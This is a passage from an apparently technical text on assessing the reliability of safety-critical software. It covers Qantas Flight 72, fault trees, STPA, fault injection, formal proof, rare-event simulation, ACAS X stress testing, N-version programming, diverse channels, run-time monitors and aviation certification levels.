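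Bishop and colleagues reply that assessors cannot avoid judgement. Even a simple claim based on 4,602 failure-free demands depends on someone's opinion that the oracle is perfect and the demands are representative. They give the example of Sizewell B, where the protection software originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection, and the regulators accepted that figure. Nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either number, or how confident they needed to be.

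CBI would have required them to state the figure, and other experts could then have challenged it. Assessors can also use formal interview methods to obtain such figures from experts. Salako and Muhammad say in the same paper that these methods aim to make judgements transparent and less biased, but do not uncover an objectively correct prior. They recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values.

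The defenders are right that an explicit opinion is better than a hidden one, but an explicit opinion can still be inaccurate. This is a serious weakness when reliability targets are demanding. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which applies CBI to self-driving cars, concludes that the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs. To find out whether such beliefs are accurate, researchers would have to check whether nine in ten of the programs that assessors call 90 per cent likely to be fault-free are in fact fault-free. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an experiment to test the reasoning from software standards to confidence in fault-freeness, and from there to predictions of failure-free operation. They point out that ordinary experience cannot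 settle the matter, because developers of safety-critical software aim for a quality at which nobody expects to see faults after construction or failures in service.

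## Searching for rare hazardous conditions

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a program has no dangerous fault should be able to say how people looked for one. Tests drawn from ordinary use seldom include rare conditions, so engineers also search directly for dangerous conditions. They reason about the design, give the program bad data, analyse the code and steer simulations towards hazardous situations. An accident to an Airbus A330 in 2008 shows how several of these methods can miss the same condition.

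### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces both movements to false data from one unit and a gap in the software meant to filter it.

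The computers need the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, because the wings lose lift if this angle is too large. Three units each supplied a value. The software normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared each value with the middle of the three. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the software held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a disagreement lasted more than one second, the software ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took one new average of units 1 and 2 without checking whether they agreed.

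Two short spikes from unit 1 could therefore defeat the filter:

| Time since the first spike began | Value from unit 1 | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | Holds the last good value, 2.3° |
| Less than 1 second | Correct again | Keeps unit 1 in use |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° again | Accepts the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |

At an angle of attack of 26° the wings would have been stalling, so the computers moved the elevators by 10° to bring the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

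The unit had probably attached one measurement's label to another's value. The ATSB could not establish what triggered this, but it knew of only three occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation of that type of unit. One of the three led to a pitch-down.

A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, including some flying after the accident, and this was the only known accident of its kind. The certification rules allowed an effect this serious at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and the ATSB judged that the design was within that limit. One case in 28 million hours is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above what the rules allowed. Airbus had also set itself a stricter objective of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, the chance of one or more such accidents in 28 million hours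 is less than 3 per cent.

At the end of 2008, only about 44 per cent of the fleet carried the type of unit that failed, so many of those hours did not test this combination.

Engineers added the 1.2-second hold when they redesigned the filter to fix a problem found during a test flight in December 1991. On that flight, units 2 and 3, whose sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft, were both briefly wrong, and the software then rejected unit 1, which was right. The engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest time that the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value, so they made the software take a new one when the hold ended. Airbus then repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests on the new design, but none of them revealed the gap.

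### Fault trees and failure modes

To build a *fault tree*, an analyst starts from a hazard and works backwards, asking what could cause it and then what could cause each of those causes. The analyst joins causes with OR if any one is enough, or with AND if all must occur together. Small probabilities add at an OR and, if the causes are independent, multiply at an AND.

Airbus's assessment listed the right hazard, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. It found that false angle-of-attack data could cause this in one way, if two units were wrong at the same time. As an illustration, if each unit had a 10⁻⁵ probability of sending undetected false data in any hour, and the units failed independently, the probability of both doing so in the same hour would be 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the objective of 10⁻⁹.

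The illustrative tree lacked a branch in which one faulty unit was enough to cause the hazard. The single case in 28 million hours suggests, very roughly, that this branch had a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 360 times the tree's total. More accurate figures for the existing branch would not have corrected the omission. Leveson, whom the ATSB quotes on this point, argues that most errors in hazard analysis come from failing to foresee all the ways a hazard can occur, although much of the effort goes into estimating probabilities.

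*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. For each component, the analyst lists its functions, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. One entry for the data unit might be "angle of attack stuck at a high value", with the effect that the software rejects the unit after one second. The method is good at tracing the effects of single, lasting failures, but it usually leaves out combinations of failures.

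The unit manufacturer's FMEA, on which Airbus partly relied, did not include repeated spikes marked as valid data. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience very few occurred on any one flight. The top-down analysis, which started from the hazard, did not independently identify this failure mode either, and the ATSB could not determine why.

Both methods depend heavily on the people who use them. A NASA report quoted by the ATSB found that safety engineers often produce substantially different fault trees for the same system. A useful record therefore includes the assumptions, the source of every probability, and the branches that the analysts considered and ruled out, with their reasons. Airbus had assumed that no fault in a single unit could defeat the filter, but the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally written this down. The ATSB doubted that doing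 so would have led to more analysis. Writing down an assumption probably doesn't lead to more analysis unless someone also has the job of trying to prove it wrong.

### STPA on one command

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from the commands that control a system instead of the components that might break. It asks how each command could be unsafe, and then how the system could come to issue it. There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "push the nose down to prevent a stall", they are:

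| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but missing | The angle of attack is too high and no command follows | The wings stall |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The angle is normal | People hit the ceiling, as on Flight 72 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The command comes after the stall has begun | The aircraft loses more height |
| Stopped too soon | The command ends while the angle is still too high | The wings stall after all |

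The analyst then looks for causes of each entry. In the second row, the computer must be using too high an angle, so the analyst traces the value from the sensor through the data unit and the filter to the elevator calculation. At the filter, the analyst would naturally ask whether the software ever uses a value without comparing it with the others. In this design, it did so at the end of every hold.

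That question is much easier to ask after the accident than it was in 1991. But an analyst can find the gap without imagining repeated spikes, by looking for any moment when the comparison is absent. Engineers can also turn the result into a testable requirement, such as "false data from one unit must never cause a nose-down command". Airbus later redesigned the filter so that incorrect data from any one unit would not affect it (ATSB, 2011, entry on this safety issue).

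System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find hazards in which every component works as specified, such as the late braking at Warsaw. It gives no probability, so it cannot show that a numerical target has been met, and it misses causes outside the analyst's diagram of the control system. The record of the analysis should contain that diagram, the table of unsafe commands, and the requirement and test for each entry. In 2011 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported early results in which STPA had found more hazardous scenarios than fault trees, but it noted that few people had yet used or evaluated the method.

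### Feeding the system bad data

In *fault injection*, testers cause a fault while the system is running, for example by changing a value in memory, cutting a connection or stopping a processor. In *robustness testing*, they make the system's inputs late, missing, contradictory or out of range. Both methods can expose weak defences that ordinary tests rarely trigger.

Airbus had the equipment to search for rare hazardous conditions. One of its simulators reproduced the complete flight-control system, accepted several hundred inputs, and let engineers inject false values and study the effects. After the accident, Airbus used a simulation to show that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would cause the first pitch-down. The second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

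Airbus said that testing every combination of inputs was impractical. A simulator with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs of inputs, and trying each pair at ten different time intervals would take almost 450,000 tests, even without varying the size or length of the spikes. But testers who had thought of two spikes from one unit would not have needed to guess the interval, because they could have varied it at random. Suppose each spike lasts half a second, and the second spike begins at a random moment in the ten seconds after the first ends. The second spike will be present at the critical moment in one test out of 20, so 59 such tests have a 95 per cent chance of getting a false value through the filter at least once.

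This combination was extremely rare in service but easy to produce in a simulator. Deciding to inject repeated spikes was harder, and the available guidance gave little help. Developers following DO-178B, an industry standard for aircraft software issued in December 1992, had to determine how incoming data might fail, "especially complex, digital data strings from an external system", but the standard did not specify which types of failure to consider. The ATSB reviewed a sample of later manuals and checklists, and none specifically mentioned multiple spikes.

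A report that a system "survived 10,000 injected faults" is hard to interpret without a list of the faults. The list should give the place, size, duration and timing of each fault, the system's response, and the types of fault that testers left out. Dividing the number of failures by the number of injections does not give the failure rate in service unless the testers know how often such faults occur in service.

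### Static analysis and formal proof

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. One common form works out the range of values that each variable can take, and reports any operation that could go wrong within that range. Given Ariane 5's trajectory, for example, such a tool could have warned that the velocity value might overflow, or become too large for its 16-bit format. The tool has to cover every possible run, so it often overestimates the ranges and raises false alarms. But if the tool and its assumptions are correct and it reports no possible overflow, then no overflow can occur.

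*Formal proof* can handle more complicated properties. A *model checker* explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, and a *theorem prover* builds a logical proof that the model has a required property. Unlike tests, these methods can show that a failure is impossible within the model, and they can produce an example of a failure if the property does not hold. Their main weakness is that large systems have too many states, so analysts usually simplify the model or examine only part of the system.

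Airbus used formal methods in developing the A330's flight controls. Its engineers wrote the functional requirements, including the rules for monitoring data, in a graphical language in which every symbol had an exact definition. They could then generate simulation software and much of the flight code automatically from the requirements. This reduced the risk of coding errors but did not protect against gaps in the requirements. On Flight 72, the computers responded to the spikes as designed.

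One limit on what a proof can establish, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that the proof itself may be wrong, because a person made a mistake or the proof software contains a fault. An assessor could in principle assign this a probability, but estimating it would be difficult. Finding an error in a proof also doesn't show how often the software fails, which could be very often or hardly ever. Littlewood and Strigini expect better techniques to make faulty proofs a much smaller problem.

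The second, more fundamental limit is that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. An analyst who assumed that Ariane 5's horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's limits could have produced a valid proof that the conversion was safe. Bridge designers can allow for an imperfect model by making the structure stronger than their calculations require. Software usually has no equivalent measure of stress, so its designers cannot add such a margin.

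These doubts limit how much confidence a proof can give an assessor. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the proof is wrong and a 5 per cent chance that the model misses something important, the assessor can be at least 94 per cent confident that the software has the property. A perfect proof tool would raise this only to 95 per cent. The record should therefore include the exact property proved, the assumptions about the surroundings, the version of the code and tools, and the parts of the system that the proof did not cover. Someone then has to check the assumptions against measurements from the real system.

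Engineers can also add component failures to a formal model and use a tool to search for combinations that cause a hazard. European aircraft manufacturers, including Airbus, developed this approach in two research projects after 2001. According to the ATSB, such analysis had begun to contribute to certifying new systems. But the projects had dealt mainly with simple, permanent failures, and the ATSB thought that in 2011 the method probably could not have handled several false inputs a specific time apart.

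### Rare-event simulation

The methods above look for dangerous conditions but do not say how often they lead to failure. Simulation can estimate this, although ordinary simulation is very slow when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the relative standard error of an estimate from *n* independent runs is

√((1 − *p*) / (*n* · *p*))

For a probability of one in a million and an error of 10 per cent, *n* is about 100 million. That many trials should produce about 100 failures, and the estimate will be within 10 per cent of the true value about two times in three.

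Now suppose that the failures occur only in one dangerous condition, which arises once in 10,000 runs, and that the system fails in 1 per cent of those cases. The overall probability is still one in a million. If engineers simulate only the dangerous condition, *p* in the formula becomes 0.01, and the same accuracy takes

0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 runs

They then multiply the measured 1 per cent by 1/10,000. This method needs about 10,000 times fewer simulation runs, but its result depends on several things that the simulation did not measure.

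Adding simulation runs does not correct errors in the assumed frequency of the hazardous condition or in the simulator. If the condition arises three times as often as the engineers believe, the estimated failure rate will be a third of the true rate. Measuring a frequency of one in 10,000 to within 10 per cent takes about a million observations of normal operation. The estimate will also be a third of the true rate if the real system fails in 3 per cent of hazardous cases and the simulated one fails in 1 per cent.

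The calculation also assumes that the system never fails outside the chosen condition. An unlisted condition that arises once in 100,000 runs and always causes a failure would raise the true probability of failure to eleven in a million. The shortcut is very good at measuring a known danger but does little to rule out others. To show with 95 per cent confidence that all the other conditions together add no more than one in ten million to that probability, engineers would need about 30 million ordinary runs without a failure.

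*Importance sampling* is a more general form of the same idea. Engineers choose dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, and give each result a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose that they draw the dangerous condition in half of 20,000 runs. Each run in that condition has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the roughly 100 failures give

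100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

The other 10,000 runs may reveal unexpected failures. Each has a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would add 10⁻⁴ to the estimate and make it about a hundred times larger. An assessor should therefore ask to see the largest weights as well as the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to self-driving cars. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results to correct for how rarely these happen in real traffic. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The method still needs accurate data on real traffic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) noted that methods for speeding up automated vehicle testing typically need fully specified prior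 beliefs, detailed data or validated simulation models.

### Adaptive stress testing of a collision-avoidance system

Importance sampling works best when engineers already have some idea of what is dangerous. *Adaptive stress testing* uses an algorithm to look for dangerous sequences of events. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed.

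The algorithm controls the random events in a simulated encounter, in this case how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. It scores a sequence of these events higher the closer it brings the aircraft together and the more probable it is. It tries many sequences, concentrates on the promising ones, and returns the highest-scoring one it has found. Without the score for probability, it could make one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment, which would be of little use for assessing ACAS X.

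Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found a near collision in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

These figures are not failure rates, because the algorithm searched for near collisions from starting positions that made them likely. In the paper's largest set of ordinary simulations, with 75 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 3.6 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 4.4 for TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. Engineers can use ordinary simulations to compare the two systems' overall safety, and stress testing to see how particular near collisions happen.

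Some of the sequences were useful to the designers. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In another, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and all received an instruction to climb at the same rate. The ACAS X team was already working on this problem.

Lee and colleagues also ran both systems through the same encounters and searched for cases in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. A new system can thus be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. An assessor needs to know about these cases before approving a replacement.

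When the algorithm finds no near collision, either none is possible from that starting position or the search missed it. The simulator also omitted sensor noise and the early traffic alerts that would make sudden manoeuvres less likely, and its pilots followed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay. Some dangerous sequences may therefore be unrealistic, and sequences that depend on faulty sensors or disobedient pilots could not appear. The record should include these settings, the amount of searching and the random seeds, so that engineers can replay every sequence on the next version.

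Flight tests can check some of these assumptions. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace during development to find problems in the design and the test methods, not to demonstrate that the system meets its safety requirements. ACAS Xa, the version that directly replaces TCAS, then flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. Such flights can show whether real pilots take longer than five seconds to respond. They are much less informative about the most dangerous encounters, because nobody would fly those on purpose.

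## Backup channels and run-time monitors

Engineers cannot prove that a search has found every dangerous condition, so they also try to keep a system safe when part of its software fails. They usually add a second *channel*, which is separate equipment and software that can perform the same safety function. If either channel can shut down a reactor, the plant is in danger only when both fail on the same demand.

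If two channels each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and fail independently, they fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million demands. Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. At 99 per cent confidence, demonstrating a pfd of 0.001 takes about 4,600 failure-free demands for each channel, while demonstrating one in a million directly for the pair takes about 4.6 million.

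Engineers have long assumed that backup hardware fails independently, because separate housings and power supplies can stop one physical breakdown from spreading. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and two teams may make the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much the assumption matters, using the example of three programs that vote, each running once a second and failing on one execution in a million. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

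Testers cannot show that the whole system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ by measuring how often the programs fail together. They would have to show that every pair fails together less often than the target, which takes as long as testing the system directly.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million inputs, drawn from an operational profile that Boeing engineers considered realistic.

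The versions were fairly reliable. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that six never failed and that the average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Groups of three with a majority vote failed on 4 inputs in 100,000, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on at most about 1.5 inputs in a million. The actual rate was about 27 times that limit, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level.

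Copying between students does not explain the correlated failures, because they all involved versions from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. Some failures on the same inputs also came from different faults, in apparently unrelated parts of the programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, that the students followed no common development standard and that 200 tests were too few. They pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams worked in six programming languages and few faults were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only screened programs the students had already tested, and that the published failure rates from earlier UCLA experiments were much worse. The six-language experiment did not test independence, because counting identical faults does not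 show how often different faults cause failures on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

NASA repeated the experiment, and its results are stronger evidence than either side's argument about methods. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. The average program failed on 6 inputs in 1,000, and the average group of three failed on 2 in 10,000. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. But by the same rough calculation, groups of three failed only about twice as often as independence predicts, compared with 27 times as often in the first experiment. An assessor therefore cannot apply one project's correction factor to another.

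Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and all these experiments used students. They said that nobody should rely on several versions of a program to meet targets like 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but they did not rule out using several versions.

### Why several versions fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers qualified for the job whose version would fail on input *x*. It measures how difficult that input is. If two teams work separately, the chance that both versions fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

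P(both fail) = Σ *p(x)* · θ(*x*)²

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose that each version has a one-in-ten chance of failing on 1 per cent of inputs and never fails on the rest. The mean of θ is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so each version fails once in 1,000 demands. The mean of θ² is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so two versions fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This is because when one version fails, the input must belong to the difficult 1 per cent, where the other version also has a one-in-ten chance of failing.

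The same pfd of 0.001 can come from many easy mistakes or a few hard inputs, and the value of a backup depends on which:

| Share of inputs that are difficult | Chance that a version fails on them | One version: failures per million | Both of two versions | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
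| 0.2 per cent | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Rare conditions tend to belong near the bottom of the table, because specifications often describe them badly or leave them out, and programmers have little experience of them. If 80 per cent of programmers misread the requirement for some rare condition, two separately written versions will both fail 64 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among three will fail 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single version. A second copy of the same program, like the backups at NATS and on Ariane 5, gives no protection against faults in that program.

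Teams that work in deliberately different ways may do better, because they may find different inputs difficult. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula, in which the covariance of the two teams' difficulties replaces the variance. If each team struggles only where the other does well, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. But nobody can measure the covariance for a particular pair of programs without observing their joint failures. Littlewood and Rushby also note that the diverse flight-control systems on Airbus aircraft had flown for very many hours, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that used diversity. This record supports diversity as a way to build systems, but an assessor cannot derive a probability of failure on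 demand from it.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in the method because language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. Cost was once the main practical objection. But if one model writes all the versions and tends to misread a requirement, θ will be high wherever that requirement matters, however many versions there are.

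### One complex channel and one simple channel

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making the channels unequal. Their example is the protection system at Sizewell B. Its primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they are fault-free. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design contains no fault that could stop it from shutting down the reactor. The assessor therefore estimates the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the complex channel, A, and the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect.

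On a randomly chosen demand, the system fails only if A fails and B fails too. If B is perfect, this cannot happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The pfd of the system is therefore at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because imperfection is a fixed property of B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once both probabilities are known, A's failure on a difficult demand gives no further information about whether B contains a fault.

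In practice an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake can spoil both estimates. Both teams may have misunderstood what the plant needs, or both channels may read the same faulty sensor. These are *common-cause failures*, in which one condition or shared fault defeats several channels together. Littlewood and Rushby give them a separate probability, *C*, and assume that the system always fails if such a cause is present:

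pfd ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻³ for A, 10⁻² for B and 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which gives

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or about one failure in 50,000 demands. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with 10⁻³ for B and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Ten times more confidence in B does not even halve the total, because *C* now accounts for nine-tenths of it.

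The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system has a safe state, and either channel can reach it alone.
- The channels share very little equipment.
- The tests of A follow the operational profile, and their oracle is sound.
- "Perfect" refers to preventing the hazard, not to meeting B's written specification.
- Nobody has found a fault in B during its final assessment. If testers do find one, Littlewood and Rushby say that developers must replace the whole channel.

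*C* is the weakest number. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could plausibly justify 10⁻⁷, but they choose 10⁻⁵ because British nuclear guidance recommends that limit for common-cause claims. This limit is a sensible precaution, but it is not based on measurements of how often designers misunderstand requirements. Littlewood and Rushby also admit nobody has experience of estimating probabilities of imperfection.

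*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, extends the analysis to the assessor's uncertainty about both channels, without requiring the assessor's beliefs about them to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸, but the remaining doubt of up to 15 per cent is large for a claim of such a low pfd.

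The argument also works for equipment that runs continuously. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply it to missed deadlines, since a correct flight-control command can be useless if it arrives late. Channel A runs all the software, and its engineers measure how long each task takes. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, in a simpler way, and its engineers use static analysis to calculate an upper limit on their running times. If A misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and the analysis of B has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, both miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours on average. The aircraft can still crash when both channels meet the deadline, if that deadline is too late to keep the aircraft stable.

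### Main controller, monitor and fallback

A simple channel may be able to detect a dangerous result even when the function itself is too complicated for it to perform. A *run-time monitor* checks another component's outputs during operation and can override them. In the arrangement Littlewood and Rushby describe for aircraft, other equipment ignores the main channel while its monitor signals an alarm. This blocks the dangerous output but leaves the function unperformed, so something else has to take over.

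Salako and Muhammad describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, called doer, checker and fallback. The main controller combines data from cameras, radar and other sensors, predicts how other road users will move, and proposes a path. The checker evaluates the path. A selector then passes it on, rejects it, or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

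Littlewood and Rushby report that ARP4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, recommends monitored designs, among others. They also cite a position paper by specialists from certification authorities in Europe and the Americas, who doubted that careful development alone could give enough confidence in complex flight-critical software. The specialists suggested diverse and redundant implementations or simple design as additional protection. Littlewood and Rushby go further and propose a monitor that is simple enough for engineers to prove correct, or one that a tool generates from a formal requirement.

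A monitor prevents harm only if it detects the danger, acts in time and hands over to something safe. Suppose that it detects 99 per cent of dangerous outputs, acts in time in 98 per cent of those cases, and that the fallback then works in 95 per cent. The whole sequence succeeds in

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 92 per cent

of cases. Perfect detection would raise this only to 93 per cent. The multiplication does not need independence, because each figure applies to the cases that passed the previous step.

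### Recognising the danger

Littlewood and Rushby expect little benefit from a monitor that checks the main software against that software's requirements, because the mistake is often in the requirements, as it was at Warsaw. They illustrate the point with an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Over Europe, two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

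Two computers managed the aircraft's fuel, and the one the system rated healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults but met the minimum standard for flight. The computer rated healthier could not send data to the rest of the aircraft, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer therefore disabled both fuel control and the low-fuel warning.

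A monitor for the hazard itself would have checked whether the tanks feeding the engines were running low. Investigators recommended that the independent warning always reach the crew. Even such a monitor needs trustworthy measurements. Littlewood and Rushby note that on Qantas Flight 72, the faulty filtering of sensor data had no diverse backup.

### Acting in time without false alarms

Salako and Muhammad give an invented log in which a monitor misses a danger. The car is 20.9 metres from another object and closing at 7.3 metres a second. If braking reduces the closing speed by 4 metres a second every second, and the object's speed stays constant, the car needs 6.7 metres to avoid a collision. That leaves 14.2 metres, or just under two seconds, for the monitor to detect the danger and the brakes to act. At twice the closing speed, braking would need 26.6 metres, so even a correct alarm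 at 20.9 metres would come too late. An assessor should therefore ask how early the monitor raises each alarm, as well as how many dangers it detects.

An earlier alarm leaves more time to respond but is more likely to be false. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million were a false alarm, it would intervene needlessly about every 28 hours.

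Littlewood and Rushby include such failures in their calculation of risk. Suppose that a demand arises once a year in their two-channel example. Adding channel B then reduces the expected number of missed demands from 0.001 a year to 0.00002. Suppose also that B has a 1 per cent chance of being prone to false alarms, in which case it produces one every 1,000 hours. The expected rate of false alarms is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 a year. B would cause about 90 false alarms for every missed demand it prevented, so it reduces risk only if a false alarm does less than one-ninetieth as much harm as a missed demand. An unnecessary reactor shutdown probably meets that condition, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway may not.

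The A340's designers may have faced this choice. Littlewood and Rushby think the warning computer ignored the independent fuel warning to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data. If so, a precaution against false alarms made missed warnings more dangerous.

False alarms are also hard to count. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. According to Salako and Muhammad, researchers either reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, or record simulated runs of the controller alone and replay them with the monitor switched on. The reconstruction has to model how other road users would have reacted, so the measured false-alarm rate is only as reliable as that model.

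### Handing over to something safe

Switching control can itself be dangerous. The JetBlue A320 probably pitched down during a switch between two flight-control computers. Testing each computer alone would not cover the switch, so testers need to force it repeatedly, at different speeds and with different faults present.

The fallback also has an operational profile of its own. Suppose that a car's fallback fails to stop safely once in 1,000 attempts on clear roads but half of the time in heavy snow, where it cannot see the edge of the road. If snow makes up 1 per cent of driving, and engineers test the fallback at random moments, they will measure a failure probability of

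0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6 per cent

But snow may also be what confuses the main controller. If nine in ten real handovers happen in snow, the fallback fails in

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 45 per cent

of them. Engineers should therefore measure the fallback's reliability in the conditions that make the monitor call on it.

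## What regulatory approval adds

An airliner with backup channels and monitors still needs a regulator's approval before it carries passengers. An assessor can treat that approval as further evidence of safety, because specialists with access to the design have accepted it. The strength of this evidence depends on what those specialists examined and how often they reject unsafe systems.

### What an aviation approval covers

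The FAA, which regulates aviation in the United States, approves complete aircraft and engines but never software on its own. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident, false signals about the thrust reversers caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off.

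Manufacturers rank each possible failure of an aircraft function by its effect, and the worse the effect, the less likely the failure has to be. A catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. No single fault may be able to cause one, however improbable that fault is. The ranking also sets a level for any software involved. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. Rushby and colleagues give the number of objectives at each level:

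| Effect of failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
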